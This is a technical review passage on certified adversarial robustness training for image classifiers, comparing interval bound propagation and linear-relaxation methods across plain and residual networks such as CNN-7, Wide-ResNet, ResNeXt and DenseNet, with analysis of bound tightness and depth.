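DenseNet-100 is smaller than its neuron count suggests. Each dense layer applies a new ReLU to every feature it receives, and the figure of 4.5 million counts the feature again each time. The convolutions produce about 1.5 million distinct values using only 748,000 parameters. The network was still too large for the hybrid zonotope at test time, so Mirman and colleagues verified it with plain intervals, though a tighter method might have proved more robustness.

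A 20-step attack left 23.8% of test images correctly classified by SkipNet-18, so its true robust accuracy lies between 21.2% and 23.8%, and a better verifier could have added at most 2.6 percentage points. The network's larger problem is its misclassification of more than 70% of unmodified images. A loose bound may still be the cause, because the bound is also used in training. In the scalar example, IBP penalised a branch that made the function more robust, and a network that loses many such branches could become easy to verify but classify poorly.

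*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) compared GPUPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation, with the less precise CR-IBP on residual networks up to ResNet-34. On networks trained with DiffAI, GPUPoly proved 420 more properties than CR-IBP. On networks trained only against attacks, GPUPoly proved 1,299 properties and CR-IBP proved none. So the less precise method can prove properties of a deep residual network only after training has fitted the weights to a bound.

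*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applied another linear relaxation to three DiffAI-trained networks at 8/255. It proved robustness for 36 of 41 candidate images on SkipNet-18 (88%), 29 of 46 on ResNet-18 (63%) and 22 of 39 on ResNet-34 (56%). The networks rank in the same order in the 2019 results, where the ratios of certified accuracy to accuracy are 75%, 69% and 56%.

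These networks have 3, 8 and 16 skip connections, so the share of provable images falls as the number of skips rises. The extra width that IBP adds at every skip connection could explain this, but the data can't distinguish that from a second explanation. Accuracy also rises with the number of skips, and a more accurate network probably gets some images right only by a narrow margin, which makes them harder to prove.

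### The small-network-first hypothesis

Mirman and colleagues observed that larger and deeper networks with more residual connections had less need for the added analysis layers. Their best runs on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 used none of these layers, while those on ResNet-Tiny and ResNet-Large used many.

The paper describes ResNet-Large as the deepest network, measured by the shortest path from input to output, that anyone had proved robust at a competitive radius with non-trivial accuracy. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 have longer paths, but they also have very short ones, so they could first learn a small provable network as an easier sub-problem.

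This leads to the small-network-first hypothesis, that the network first learns to be provably robust without its residual branches, and then uses a branch where this doesn't hurt provability too much. In the width formula, each branch factor a would fall close to zero early in training, so the bound would depend mainly on the short paths. Later, a would grow in blocks where better classification justifies the added width.

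The mechanism is plausible because IBP pushes branches towards zero, and an identity path preserves the gradient while they are small. However, the network may not start out small. The listings contain no normalisation between layers, so the starting weights alone set the initial interval widths. If ResNet-18 started from the popular initialisation that Shi and colleagues analysed, their formula implies that its longest path multiplies the width by about 4 × 10¹⁸ and its shortest by about 2 × 10⁴. Nearly all the initial width would then come from paths through many branches, and training would have to shrink those branches before the bound resembled that of a small network.

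It is also unclear which small network this would be. On ResNet-18's shortest path, only the first convolution combines neighbouring pixels. The three 1×1 convolutions that follow each keep every second row and column. The fully connected layers then receive a 4 × 4 grid of positions, each based on a 3 × 3 patch of the image. Together these patches cover 121 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or about 12%. A classifier that uses so little of the image is a poor first stage, so a useful small network would need at least some of the branches. DenseNet-100 avoids this problem because it reduces resolution by averaging.

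### How well the runs support the hypothesis

Mirman and colleagues did not test the first observation directly. They report no run of ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or DenseNet-100 with the added analysis layers, so their results don't show whether the layers would have helped those networks. On SkipNet-18, where they did make the comparison, the added layers and the intermediate loss together lowered certified accuracy by two points. SkipNet-18 has the fewest skip connections of the six networks and the longest shortest path. If networks with fewer skip connections have a greater need for analysis layers, the layers should have helped SkipNet-18.

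The claim about ResNet-Large does not match the layer listings. ResNet-Large's shortest path crosses 10 weight layers, and SkipNet-18's crosses 17. Without the 1×1 convolutions on the skip paths, the counts are 3 and 14. SkipNet-18 is therefore deeper by this measure, and its certified accuracy is seven times that of ResNet-Large.

ResNet-Large's 3.0% also has a simpler explanation, which is that training stopped before warm-up had finished. An epoch took 527 seconds, so Mirman and colleagues halted training after 100 epochs. According to ETH SRI, this recipe keeps the bound's radius at zero for 30 epochs and then raises it to 8/255 over the next 150, so it would have reached about 3.7/255 by epoch 100. The paper gives the two durations the other way round, in which case the radius would still have been zero. The recipe also includes an attack loss, which used the full radius of 8/255 from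 the start. But on either schedule, training stopped before the bound reached 8/255, the radius at which Mirman and colleagues tested the network, so the result provides very little evidence about depth.

SkipNet-18 and ResNet-18 come closest to a matched pair, with the same convolutions and 558,080 neurons each. ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks, five of which have an identity skip. SkipNet-18 lacks those five skips and keeps only the three shortcuts with 1×1 convolutions, although the paper's text mentions four residual connections. ResNet-18's accuracy is 3.9 points higher and its certified accuracy 1.1 points higher, both in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

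But SkipNet-18 and ResNet-18 also differ in their training recipes. ResNet-18's recipe draws its sub-boxes from a different distribution, enlarges the sampling region gradually and has no weight penalty. Such changes can matter as much as the skip connections. Five runs of ResNet-Tiny without added analysis layers differed only in recipe and, in one case, in training length, by 50 epochs. Their accuracies ranged from 28.2% to 33.6% and their certified accuracies from 17.7% to 19.6%. Both ranges are wider than the corresponding gaps between SkipNet-18 and ResNet-18.

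The effect was larger in another pair of ResNet-Tiny runs. With the denser arrangement of analysis layers, one recipe gave 28.9% accuracy and 19.2% certified accuracy. A variant that sampled uniformly and lowered the bound's final weight from 0.5 to 0.35 gave 40.2% accuracy and 23.2% certified accuracy. The number of epochs may also have differed, but the architecture did not. The four-point gain in certified accuracy is larger than the spread among the six main networks, excluding ResNet-Large.

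The strongest reason for doubt is in the paper's own appendix, which lists networks without any skip connections at the same radius.

| Plain network | Neurons | ReLU layers | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFNN (fully connected) | 500 | 5 | 33.5% | 19.0% |
| ConvSmall | 4,852 | 3 | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| ConvMed | 6,244 | 3 | 43.6% | 24.7% |
| ConvBig | 62,464 | 6 | 46.0% | 25.2% |
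| ConvLargeIBP | 229,576 | 6 | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| TruncatedVGG | 197,120 | 5 | 45.9% | 27.0% |

All five plain convolutional networks beat DenseNet-100 and every residual network in both accuracy and certified accuracy. ConvLargeIBP, with six ReLU layers, leads the best residual network by 6.0 points in accuracy and 4.0 points in certified accuracy. Even ConvSmall, with three ReLU layers and about 125,000 parameters, beats ResNet-Tiny, which has 18 million parameters. The appendix doesn't name the training recipe for the plain networks, so a better recipe could account for part of their lead.

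It is still a problem for the second half of the hypothesis. If a residual network first learned a small provable network and then used only the branches that did little harm to provability, we would expect it to finish about as well as a good small network, or better. All six finished below ConvSmall. The small network inside ResNet-18 may be much worse than ConvSmall, because its shortest path covers so few pixels. In that case the hypothesis might describe the order of learning correctly, but short paths would have little practical value in this design.

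The results show that networks whose longest path has 36 or even 100 weight layers can be trained with interval bounds, but not that the short paths made this possible. SkipNet-18 has no path shorter than 17 layers and still trained once its recipe sampled sub-boxes. The baseline recipe failed on SkipNet-18, and Mirman and colleagues report no run of ResNet-18 with that recipe. A successful run would have been much better evidence that the skips help.

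Accuracies measured at the end of training can't show the order in which a network's paths were learned. The final scores could be the same whether the branches stayed near zero throughout, became active late, or trained together with the other paths. Distinguishing these cases would require recording the interval width of each branch during warm-up and checking whether the short paths became provable first. Mirman and colleagues report no such measurements and present the idea as a hypothesis.

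## Plain and residual networks under the same certified training, 2018 to 2026

The 2019 runs changed the training recipe along with the architecture, so they can't isolate the effect of skip connections. Three other papers come closer because each trains its plain and residual networks with the same method. Residual networks did slightly better than plain ones when training used a linear relaxation throughout, and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 when training ended with interval bounds. Most of the gaps are below two percentage points, and the networks also differ in width, size and final layers.

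### Linear relaxation from start to finish

In 2018, Wong and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 using the relaxation whose dual network reverses the skip connections. The small network has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. The large one has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units. The ResNet has four residual blocks with 16 to 64 filters. Each run lasted 60 epochs, and the radius grew to its target over the first 20.

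The computation needed for the exact bound can grow with the square of the number of hidden units, which is impractical for a ResNet with 107,496 hidden units. Most of that computation goes into sums of absolute values, such as ‖v‖₁ for a long vector v. Wong and colleagues estimate these sums with random numbers. If the entries of r are independent draws from a standard Cauchy distribution, the median of |v·r| over many draws of r approximates ‖v‖₁, and the network can compute v·r without writing out v. With 50 draws, the computation grows only linearly with network size. An epoch still took 1,685 seconds for the ResNet, compared with 466 for the large network and 48 for the small one.

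| Network | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified by a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 215,000 | 2/255 | 61.09% | 47.25% | 60.65% |
| Large | 2.5 million | 2/255 | 68.72% | 53.41% | 61.16% |
| ResNet | 4.2 million | 2/255 | 68.28% | 53.89% | 63.59% |
| Small | 215,000 | 8/255 | 27.76% | 20.75% | 28.29% |
| Large | 2.5 million | 8/255 | 19.44% | 16.57% | 20.76% |
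| ResNet | 4.2 million | 8/255 | 28.67% | 21.78% | 29.05% |

At a radius of 2/255, the ResNet and the large plain network perform almost equally. The ResNet's certified accuracy is 0.48 points higher, and its standard accuracy is 0.44 points lower. Under the l2 norm, at a radius of 36/255, the ResNet is better on both measures, with a certified accuracy of 51.96% against 50.60% for the plain network.

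At 8/255, the large plain network does worse than the small one. Its main problem is poor classification rather than a loose bound, since a proof succeeds for 85% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 75% for the small network and 76% for the ResNet. Wong and colleagues observe that the certified loss acts as a penalty on the weights, which grows with the radius and often drives many filters to exactly zero. In a plain network, a layer with few working filters restricts every layer after it, whereas a residual block still passes on its input. This could explain why the ResNet avoided the large network's loss of accuracy despite having more parameters. But the evidence is one reported result per network, and the two networks differ in more than their skip connections.

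The 2018 ResNet had a narrow lead at 2/255, but Shi and colleagues later reported 56.39% at that radius for a plain seven-layer network, 2.5 points above the ResNet. The training method had changed as well as the architecture, although both networks were trained with a linear relaxation to the end.

### Cascades

The last column of the table is for cascades, which are sequences of networks. Wong and colleagues trained one network, removed the training images that they could certify with it, trained a second network on the rest, and continued in the same way. For a test image, the cascade returns the first certified prediction in the sequence.

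Cascades raised the certified share for every network, and the ResNet cascade had the highest share at both l-infinity radii. At 2/255, however, cascading lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 68.28% to 64.07%. With l2 perturbations, the large plain cascade and the ResNet cascade were nearly equal, at 58.64% and 58.56%.

However, a certificate from one network in a cascade does not prove that the cascade will give the same answer throughout the radius. Suppose the input is a single number and the radius is 1. The first network answers "dog" above −0.5 and "cat" below it, while the second always answers "cat". At an input of 0, the first network has no certificate, because it answers "cat" at −1, which is within the radius. The second network has one, so the cascade answers "cat" and counts the input as certified. At 0.9, the first network answers "dog" everywhere within the radius, so the cascade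 answers "dog", even though 0.9 is within the radius of the input it counted as certified for "cat".

The cascade percentages may therefore overstate certified accuracy as defined for a single network. For comparing architectures, the single-network results are safer.

### A relaxation during warm-up

Linear-relaxation code used to need a separate derivation for each type of network. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated the derivation for any network that software can represent as a graph of operations. They then trained four architectures with identical settings on each dataset:

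- CNN-7, a plain network with five convolutional layers, a hidden fully connected layer of 512 units and an output layer
- a DenseNet with three dense blocks of two, four and four layers
- a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with unusually many channels per layer
- a ResNeXt, a residual network whose convolutions divide the channels into groups.

Their method bounds the hidden layers with IBP and then makes one backward pass with a linear relaxation. As the radius grows, the loss shifts from the relaxed bound to the IBP bound. On CIFAR-10, the last 1,100 of 2,000 epochs use IBP alone, and so does the final verification. The relaxation therefore affects only the weights from which IBP-only training starts.

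Xu and colleagues made certified training practical for the DenseNet and the Wide-ResNet by bounding the loss directly. Bounding the class scores takes one backward calculation per class, but the loss is a single number and needs only one. Both networks ran out of memory on four graphics cards at the standard batch size without this change. Training with it took about four times as long as ordinary training.

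The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255. The first three percentages come from training with the relaxation, and the last comes from training with IBP alone.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy, IBP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 46.29% | 35.69% | 33.38% | 30.44% |
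| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 43.97% | 34.91% | 32.43% | 30.41% |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.11% | 35.58% | 32.23% | 29.96% |
| ResNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 46.15% | 35.84% | 31.75% | 29.59% |
| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet | 21.58% | 19.04% | 12.69% | 12.04% |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet | 22.04% | 19.48% | 14.56% | 13.13% |
| Wide-ResNet | TinyImageNet | 27.82% | 20.52% | 15.86% | 14.85% |
| ResNeXt | TinyImageNet | 21.42% | 20.20% | 13.05% | 12.30% |

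On CIFAR-10, CNN-7 has the highest certified accuracy, but the two residual networks, the Wide-ResNet and the ResNeXt, withstand attacks about as well. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 2.3 points for CNN-7, 2.5 for the DenseNet, 3.4 for the Wide-ResNet and 4.1 for the ResNeXt. We would expect this pattern if adding intervals at skip connections loosened the bound but concatenating features, as in the DenseNet, did not. The gap is only an upper limit on how loose the bound is, though, because a stronger attack might break some of the images that survived.

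The same pattern does not hold on TinyImageNet, where the Wide-ResNet has the smallest gap, at 4.7 points, compared with 6.4 for CNN-7. All three networks with skip or dense connections also beat CNN-7 in certified accuracy, the Wide-ResNet by 3.2 points. But Xu and colleagues used a widening factor of 10 on TinyImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10. With 200 classes, the extra channels may matter more than the skip connections.

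The gains from the relaxation are also inconclusive. The relaxation tracks cancellation between a skip path and its branch, which IBP misses. If missing this cancellation were the main obstacle early in training, residual networks should gain the most from the relaxation. On CIFAR-10, however, the plain CNN-7 gained the most, at 2.9 points against 2.0 to 2.3 for the others, while on TinyImageNet it gained the least.

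Xu and colleagues also trained a Wide-ResNet on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. It reached 16.23% accuracy and 8.73% certified accuracy at 1/255. They cite 6.13% certified accuracy for an earlier model trained with IBP, but report no plain network trained with their own method on this dataset.

### How interval widths grow at initialisation

A year later, Shi and colleagues used the same CNN-7, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt designs. They give the growth factor for interval widths at initialisation as n/2 times the average absolute weight, which follows from the IBP rule in a few steps.

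Let Δ be a neuron's interval width before the ReLU and δ its width afterwards. For layer i, IBP gives

Δᵢ = |Wᵢ|·δᵢ₋₁.

Each neuron adds up n products of an absolute weight and an incoming width, where n is its number of inputs. Starting weights are random and independent of the incoming widths, so the expected width is

E(Δᵢ) = n·E|W|·E(δᵢ₋₁).

The ReLU then halves the expected width. Because the starting weights are symmetric about zero, an interval is as likely as its mirror image. Take [−1, 3], which has width 4. The ReLU maps it to [0, 3] and maps its mirror image, [−3, 1], to [0, 1]. The new widths are 3 and 1, with an average of 2. The same happens for every interval, since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for any number t. Each layer therefore multiplies the expected width by a growth factor:

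E(Δᵢ) = (n/2)·E|W|·E(Δᵢ₋₁).

The popular initialisation's factor of √n/4 comes from weights that are uniform between −1/√n and 1/√n, with an average absolute value of 1/(2√n). For normally distributed weights with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ·√(2/π). Setting the growth factor to 1 gives

σ = √(2π)/n.

Shi and colleagues call this IBP initialisation. For a 3×3 convolution over 64 channels, n is 576 and σ is about 0.0044. Kaiming initialisation, which keeps the size of ordinary signals steady in a ReLU network, uses about 0.059.

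No choice of σ can keep both signals and interval widths steady from layer to layer. A sum of n signals grows with √n because their random signs make them partly cancel, while a sum of n widths grows with n because widths are never negative. With n = 576, Kaiming initialisation keeps the signal steady but multiplies the widths by 13.5 per layer, and IBP initialisation keeps the widths steady but divides the signal by 13.5. In both cases, the ratio of width to signal grows by a factor of 13.5 per layer.

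Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker signal may harm early warm-up, which is still close to ordinary training. In their CNN-7 tests, the new initialisation alone lowered certified accuracy from 32.99% to 32.37%. It helped only when combined with the penalties on loose bounds and unbalanced ReLUs, raising certified accuracy from 33.66% to 34.42%.

### The correction for residual blocks

A residual connection adds the width of the incoming interval to that of the branch, giving Δᵢ + Δᵢ₋₁. Under IBP initialisation the two widths are equal on average, so each connection doubles the interval width, whatever n is. In the worked example's notation, a = 1, so the factor per block is 1 + a = 2. Three blocks multiply the width by 8, and the 16 blocks of a ResNet-34 would multiply it by 65,536.

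Shi and colleagues propose removing the doubling by dividing the weights after each residual connection by 2, which is equivalent to halving the sum x + g(x). They give this as an example of how to extend the analysis and don't mention it when describing their training runs.

Halving the sum keeps the width steady, but to make the network start small, a designer would have to shrink the branches alone. With a = 1, every path through the blocks contributes equally to the width. In a stack of ten blocks, 672 of the 1,024 paths cross four, five or six branches, so these mid-length paths account for about two thirds of the width.

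### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts a neuron's average over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation s, then applies a trainable scale γ and shift. For interval training, Shi and colleagues calculate the average and s from the unperturbed images and apply the same transformation to both ends of each interval. This multiplies each interval's width by |γ|/s.

Wong and colleagues had warned against normalisation. They found that it may help training converge but makes the bound worse, because centring ReLU inputs around zero makes more of their intervals straddle zero, where a linear relaxation is loose.

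Shi and colleagues found that the same centring helps with IBP because it counteracts the drift towards dead ReLUs, which are always off. In CNN-7 without normalisation, 90.6% of the ReLUs were dead at the end of training. The following runs separate the two steps of normalisation, with the rest of the recipe unchanged.

| Normalisation | ReLUs always off | ReLUs always on | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
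| None | 90.6% | 7.4% | 30.09% |
| Subtracting the average | 84.7% | 13.5% | 31.93% |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | 80.4% | 16.9% | 32.22% |
| Both | 75.9% | 21.3% | 34.42% |

The two findings are compatible because normalisation can loosen the bound for given weights and still lead training to better weights, by keeping more neurons in use. The gain also depends on which layers are normalised. With otherwise ordinary IBP training, normalising only the convolutional layers of CNN-7 raised certified accuracy from 30.57% to 30.79%. Also normalising the hidden fully connected layer, which Xu and colleagues had not done, raised it to 32.99%.

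Normalisation also cancels much of the effect of initialisation. If every weight in a layer shrinks by a factor of ten, so does s, and the normalised output barely changes. Halving the weights after a residual connection likewise has almost no direct effect if normalisation follows them.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation may weaken the effect of their IBP initialisation, but they still measured a difference. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the growth in bound width from the first layer of CNN-7 to the last was 11.56 with the initialisation and 16.29 without it. A few epochs later, the values were 11.24 and 11.90. A possible explanation is that a training step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more, so the bounds tighten sooner.

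If a residual branch ends in normalisation, shrinking its convolutional weights does not shrink its output, so training has to reduce the normalisation's scale parameter γ to switch the branch off. Since γ usually starts at 1, the branch begins at full strength, and IBP initialisation does not change that. These networks can still learn short paths first, but their starting weights do not favour it.

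### Plain and residual networks in 2021

Shi and colleagues obtained the certified accuracies below using normalisation after every layer, the new initialisation and the warm-up penalties. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The ± values are standard deviations over five runs for CNN-7 and three for the other networks, except on TinyImageNet, where each result comes from a single run.

| Dataset | Radius | Epochs | CNN-7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
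|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 70 | 88.97 ± 0.13% | 88.24 ± 0.07% | 86.57 ± 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70 | 31.19 ± 0.24% | 31.29 ± 0.29% | 29.38 ± 0.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 160 | 34.42 ± 0.32% | 34.09 ± 0.14% | 33.09 ± 0.40% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 80 | 17.64% | 17.25% | 14.22% |

On CIFAR-10, CNN-7 and the Wide-ResNet are nearly equal. After 160 epochs they differ by 0.33 points, or 33 of the 10,000 test images, which is about twice the standard error of the difference. After 70 epochs the Wide-ResNet is 0.10 points ahead. The ResNeXt's deficit of 1.33 points after 160 epochs is too large to be explained by random variation between runs. On MNIST, both residual networks are clearly behind CNN-7.

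The ranking after 160 epochs is the same with or without the new initialisation and penalties. Ordinary IBP training with full normalisation gave 32.99% for CNN-7, 32.55% for the Wide-ResNet and 31.72% for the ResNeXt. The additions raised all three by about 1.4 to 1.5 points, so they did not favour residual networks on this dataset. On MNIST they helped the ResNeXt more, by 1.9 points compared with 1.0 for CNN-7.

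Shi and colleagues state that their initialisation is more useful in deep networks, where the bounds explode more severely. Their evidence is one pair of training curves for the ResNeXt on TinyImageNet, in which the new initialisation lowers the verified error on the training images, mostly in the early epochs. They don't compare shallower and deeper versions of the same network.

The Wide-ResNet's 2020 lead on TinyImageNet later disappeared. CNN-7 rose from 12.69% to 17.64%, while the Wide-ResNet rose from 15.86% to 17.25%. However, the new Wide-ResNet was a fifth the size of the old one, both networks had more normalisation, and the test images were no longer cropped. The earlier lead may have come from the Wide-ResNet's size, or from CNN-7's lack of normalisation in an important layer.

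### What else differed between the networks

Each of the three papers compares separate designs, and none retrains a residual network with its skip connections removed. Several differences other than the skip connections could therefore explain the small gaps.

The residual networks are not much deeper than the plain one. The Wide-ResNet has six convolutional layers in its three blocks, followed by two fully connected layers. Even with another convolution before the blocks, its longest path would cross nine weight layers, compared with seven in CNN-7. A tie between these networks is therefore little evidence of whether skip paths would help train a 30-layer network.

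Size is harder to compare because most of CNN-7's weights are in one layer. Its hidden fully connected layer has 32,768 inputs and 512 neurons, or about 16.8 million weights, while its five convolutional layers have about 0.4 million in total. How a network passes features to its fully connected layer may therefore matter more than its blocks do. Shi and colleagues found that average pooling before that layer harmed the Wide-ResNet under every training method, so they removed it. Xu and colleagues' Wide-ResNet still had the pooling and was half as wide on CIFAR-10.

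The Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt required more computation than CNN-7 but did not reach higher certified accuracy. At the full radius on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 115 seconds for the Wide-ResNet, 103 for the ResNeXt, and 55 for CNN-7.

The ResNeXt's deficit may have little to do with skips. Its grouped convolutions split the channels into two halves, and each output receives only one. For 64 channels, this cuts n from 576 to 288 and lowers the growth factor under the popular initialisation from 6 to 4.2. The bounds start tighter, but each neuron receives less information. On TinyImageNet, Shi and colleagues also narrowed the ResNeXt's bottleneck, the reduced set of channels inside each block, to a width of 8, compared with 32 on CIFAR-10. The ResNeXt's TinyImageNet accuracy was only 21.09%, against 25.71% for CNN-7. A network with too few channels would produce the same result with or without skip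 connections.

Tuning may have given CNN-7 a small advantage. Shi and colleagues tested the parts of their recipe, and the strength of its penalties, only on CNN-7, then used the same penalty strength for all three networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effect was probably small, since CNN-7 itself did slightly better with a stronger penalty than the one they chose. The average pooling was also removed to help the Wide-ResNet.

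### Interval-based methods of 2025 and 2026

The newest of these comparisons dates from 2021, so none covers the interval-based methods of 2025 and 2026. Their ranking of plain and residual networks may not hold under newer methods, because methods that combine intervals with attacks change the penalty on residual branches.

For example, if SABR's small box has a tenth of the full half-width and lies where no ReLU switches on or off, every interval in the network is also a tenth as wide, and so is the extra width that IBP adds at skip connections. Training would then put less pressure on correcting branches to shrink, and more of them might remain.

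A proof must still cover the full region. IBP would be very loose on a network with many correcting branches, so the final verification would depend on a linear relaxation or an exact solver. Residual networks might gain more than plain ones from such methods, but confirming this would require training the same blocks with and without their skip paths and using the same verifier for both.

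## Depth without skip connections: networks of 3 to 13 layers

Mao and colleagues measured the effect of depth alone, using networks without skip connections. In their IBP runs on CIFAR-10, a seven-layer network fitted the training images best and deeper ones did worse. Their theoretical explanation is that the interval bounds of such a network, when randomly initialised, loosen exponentially with depth.

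### Tightness of a chain

Tightness, the smallest correct width divided by the IBP width, extends from two linear layers to a deep linear network, which is a chain of any number of layers without ReLUs. The chain computes the same function as one layer whose matrix is the product of all the weight matrices, but IBP takes absolute values at every layer. For L layers and an input radius of ε,

- smallest correct half-width = |W_L ··· W₂W₁|·ε
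- IBP half-width = |W_L| ··· |W₂||W₁|·ε.

The loss compounds with depth. For example, if x and y each lie between −1 and 1 and a layer turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), two such layers output (2x, 2y). The true half-width is then 2, but IBP computes 4. After four layers the true half-width is 4 and IBP's is 16, and after six they are 8 and 64, so each additional pair of layers halves the tightness.

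Wide layers lose much more. Mao and colleagues calculated the expected widths for two layers with d hidden neurons between them and independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the weights in the two layers. Each entry of |W₂||W₁| is a sum of d positive products that average (2/π)σ₁σ₂, so it grows in proportion to d. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d products with random signs, which partly cancel. Its average absolute value is only about √(2d/π)·σ₁σ₂. The ratio of the expected widths is therefore

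τ(d) ≈ √(π/(2d)).

The exact expression gives τ = 1 for a single hidden neuron, because nothing can cancel. For 500 hidden neurons, about as many as in CNN-7's hidden fully connected layer, τ is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as it needs to be.

For longer chains, the proof groups the layers into pairs. Each pair contributes a factor of at most τ(d), where d is the smallest hidden width, so the tightness of L layers is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. Six layers with hidden widths of 500 have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the IBP box is at least 5,700 times too wide.

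The true figure is far worse, because this limit accounts for cancellation within each pair but not between pairs. In wide linear networks, every layer after the first divides the figure by about √(2d/π), the same factor that Krukowski and colleagues found for orthogonal matrices. For six layers, the figure is roughly 0.056⁵, less than one in a million.

ReLUs increase tightness slightly because, at random initialisation, about half of the hidden neurons are off for any given input, which leaves fewer terms to cancel. Mao and colleagues prove that ReLUs raise the tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of √2, from 0.056 to about 0.079 for 500 neurons. They also measured CNN-7-style networks at initialisation and found that tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, both with and without ReLUs, as the theory predicts.

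### Why smaller weights don't help

The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ cancel out of the formula for τ. Dividing all the weights of one layer by ten shrinks both half-widths by a factor of ten, so their ratio stays the same. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues, which keeps interval widths steady from layer to layer, therefore leaves tightness unchanged.

Mao and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the IBP loss and tightness of networks initialised that way. As depth increased, the loss fell only slightly, while tightness fell exponentially. The intervals stayed narrow, but the true output ranges became far narrower.

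Carefully chosen starting weights prevent overflow and exploding gradients, but they don't make the bound tight. For that, training has to change the signs of the weights or set some of them to zero.

### The signs that make IBP exact

The condition for exactness in the worked example is that all contributions from an input to an output share a sign. Non-negative weights always satisfy it. Mao and colleagues show that other weights can too, but that the condition leaves little freedom.

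If IBP is exact for a two-layer network with no zero weights, then for any two inputs and two outputs, the signs of three of the four input-output effects determine the fourth. For example, if brightening pixel A raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog", and brightening pixel B raises the score for "cat", then brightening pixel B must also raise the score for "dog". The network therefore cannot use pixel B to tell the two classes apart by moving their scores in opposite directions.

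The proof uses one hidden neuron. Its four contributions use two incoming and two outgoing weights, each twice, so the product of the contributions is a square and must be positive. Each contribution has the same sign as the corresponding overall effect, so the product of the four overall effects is also positive.

For a network with d inputs and d outputs, this leaves 2d − 1 free signs out of d². With d = 10, the designer can choose 19 signs, and those determine the other 81. The conditions are stricter for longer chains because more terms have to agree.

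Zero weights relax the restriction. For example, if the first layer is the identity, each input reaches each output through only one hidden neuron, and IBP is exact whatever the second layer's weights are.

### How tight trained networks are

The smallest correct box of a ReLU network is hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness on an input box around each image small enough that no ReLU switches on or off. Inside that box the network is linear, and the formulas above apply once the rows of inactive neurons are set to zero. On a three-layer MNIST network, this estimate differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% up to a radius of 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1.

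They also prove that IBP training favours tighter weights in linear networks. A small step in the direction that raises tightness fastest never widens the gap between the certified loss and the ordinary loss. However, the theorem assumes that tightness is the same for every input-output pair and that a change in the weights affects the true width by a much smaller proportion than the IBP width. Real networks may not meet these conditions, so the measurements are better evidence.

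The table gives their results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. PGD is ordinary adversarial training. COLT is a certified training method that does not use interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Method | Radius | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
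| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP training brings tightness close to 1, and standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. At radius 2/255, the tightest network also has the lowest certified accuracy. A strong verifier can prove robustness where IBP fails, so a network does not need tight interval bounds at this radius. The restrictions that make the bounds tight also reduce accuracy. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

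For SABR, tightness depends mainly on the size of the small box rather than on the full radius. When Mao and colleagues shrank that box for a CNN-7 at 2/255, both accuracies rose until its half-width was about 0.4 times that of the full box.

### The depth sweep

Mao and colleagues then used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They measured IBP-certified accuracy on the training images, which shows how well each network fitted the certified loss. They expected deeper networks to fit better because they can represent more functions.

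Certified accuracy on the training images rose with depth up to seven layers and then dropped. Tightness fell rapidly up to seven layers and then rose again. Overfitting can't explain the drop in accuracy, because an overfitted network does well on its training images.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to training that regularises the deeper networks too strongly. These networks start with much looser bounds, so training has to restrict their weights more to bring the certified loss down. Beyond seven layers, the harm from this restriction outweighs the benefit of the extra layers. The result also fits the popularity of the seven-layer CNN-7 in this field.

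Failed training could have caused the rise in tightness, rather than the other way around. A layer with only one active neuron has a tightness of 1, and IBP training is known to leave many ReLUs stuck at zero. If more neurons were stuck in the 13-layer network than in the 7-layer one, tightness would rise and accuracy would fall without any useful tightening of the bound. Measuring the share of active neurons at each depth would help to separate the two explanations.

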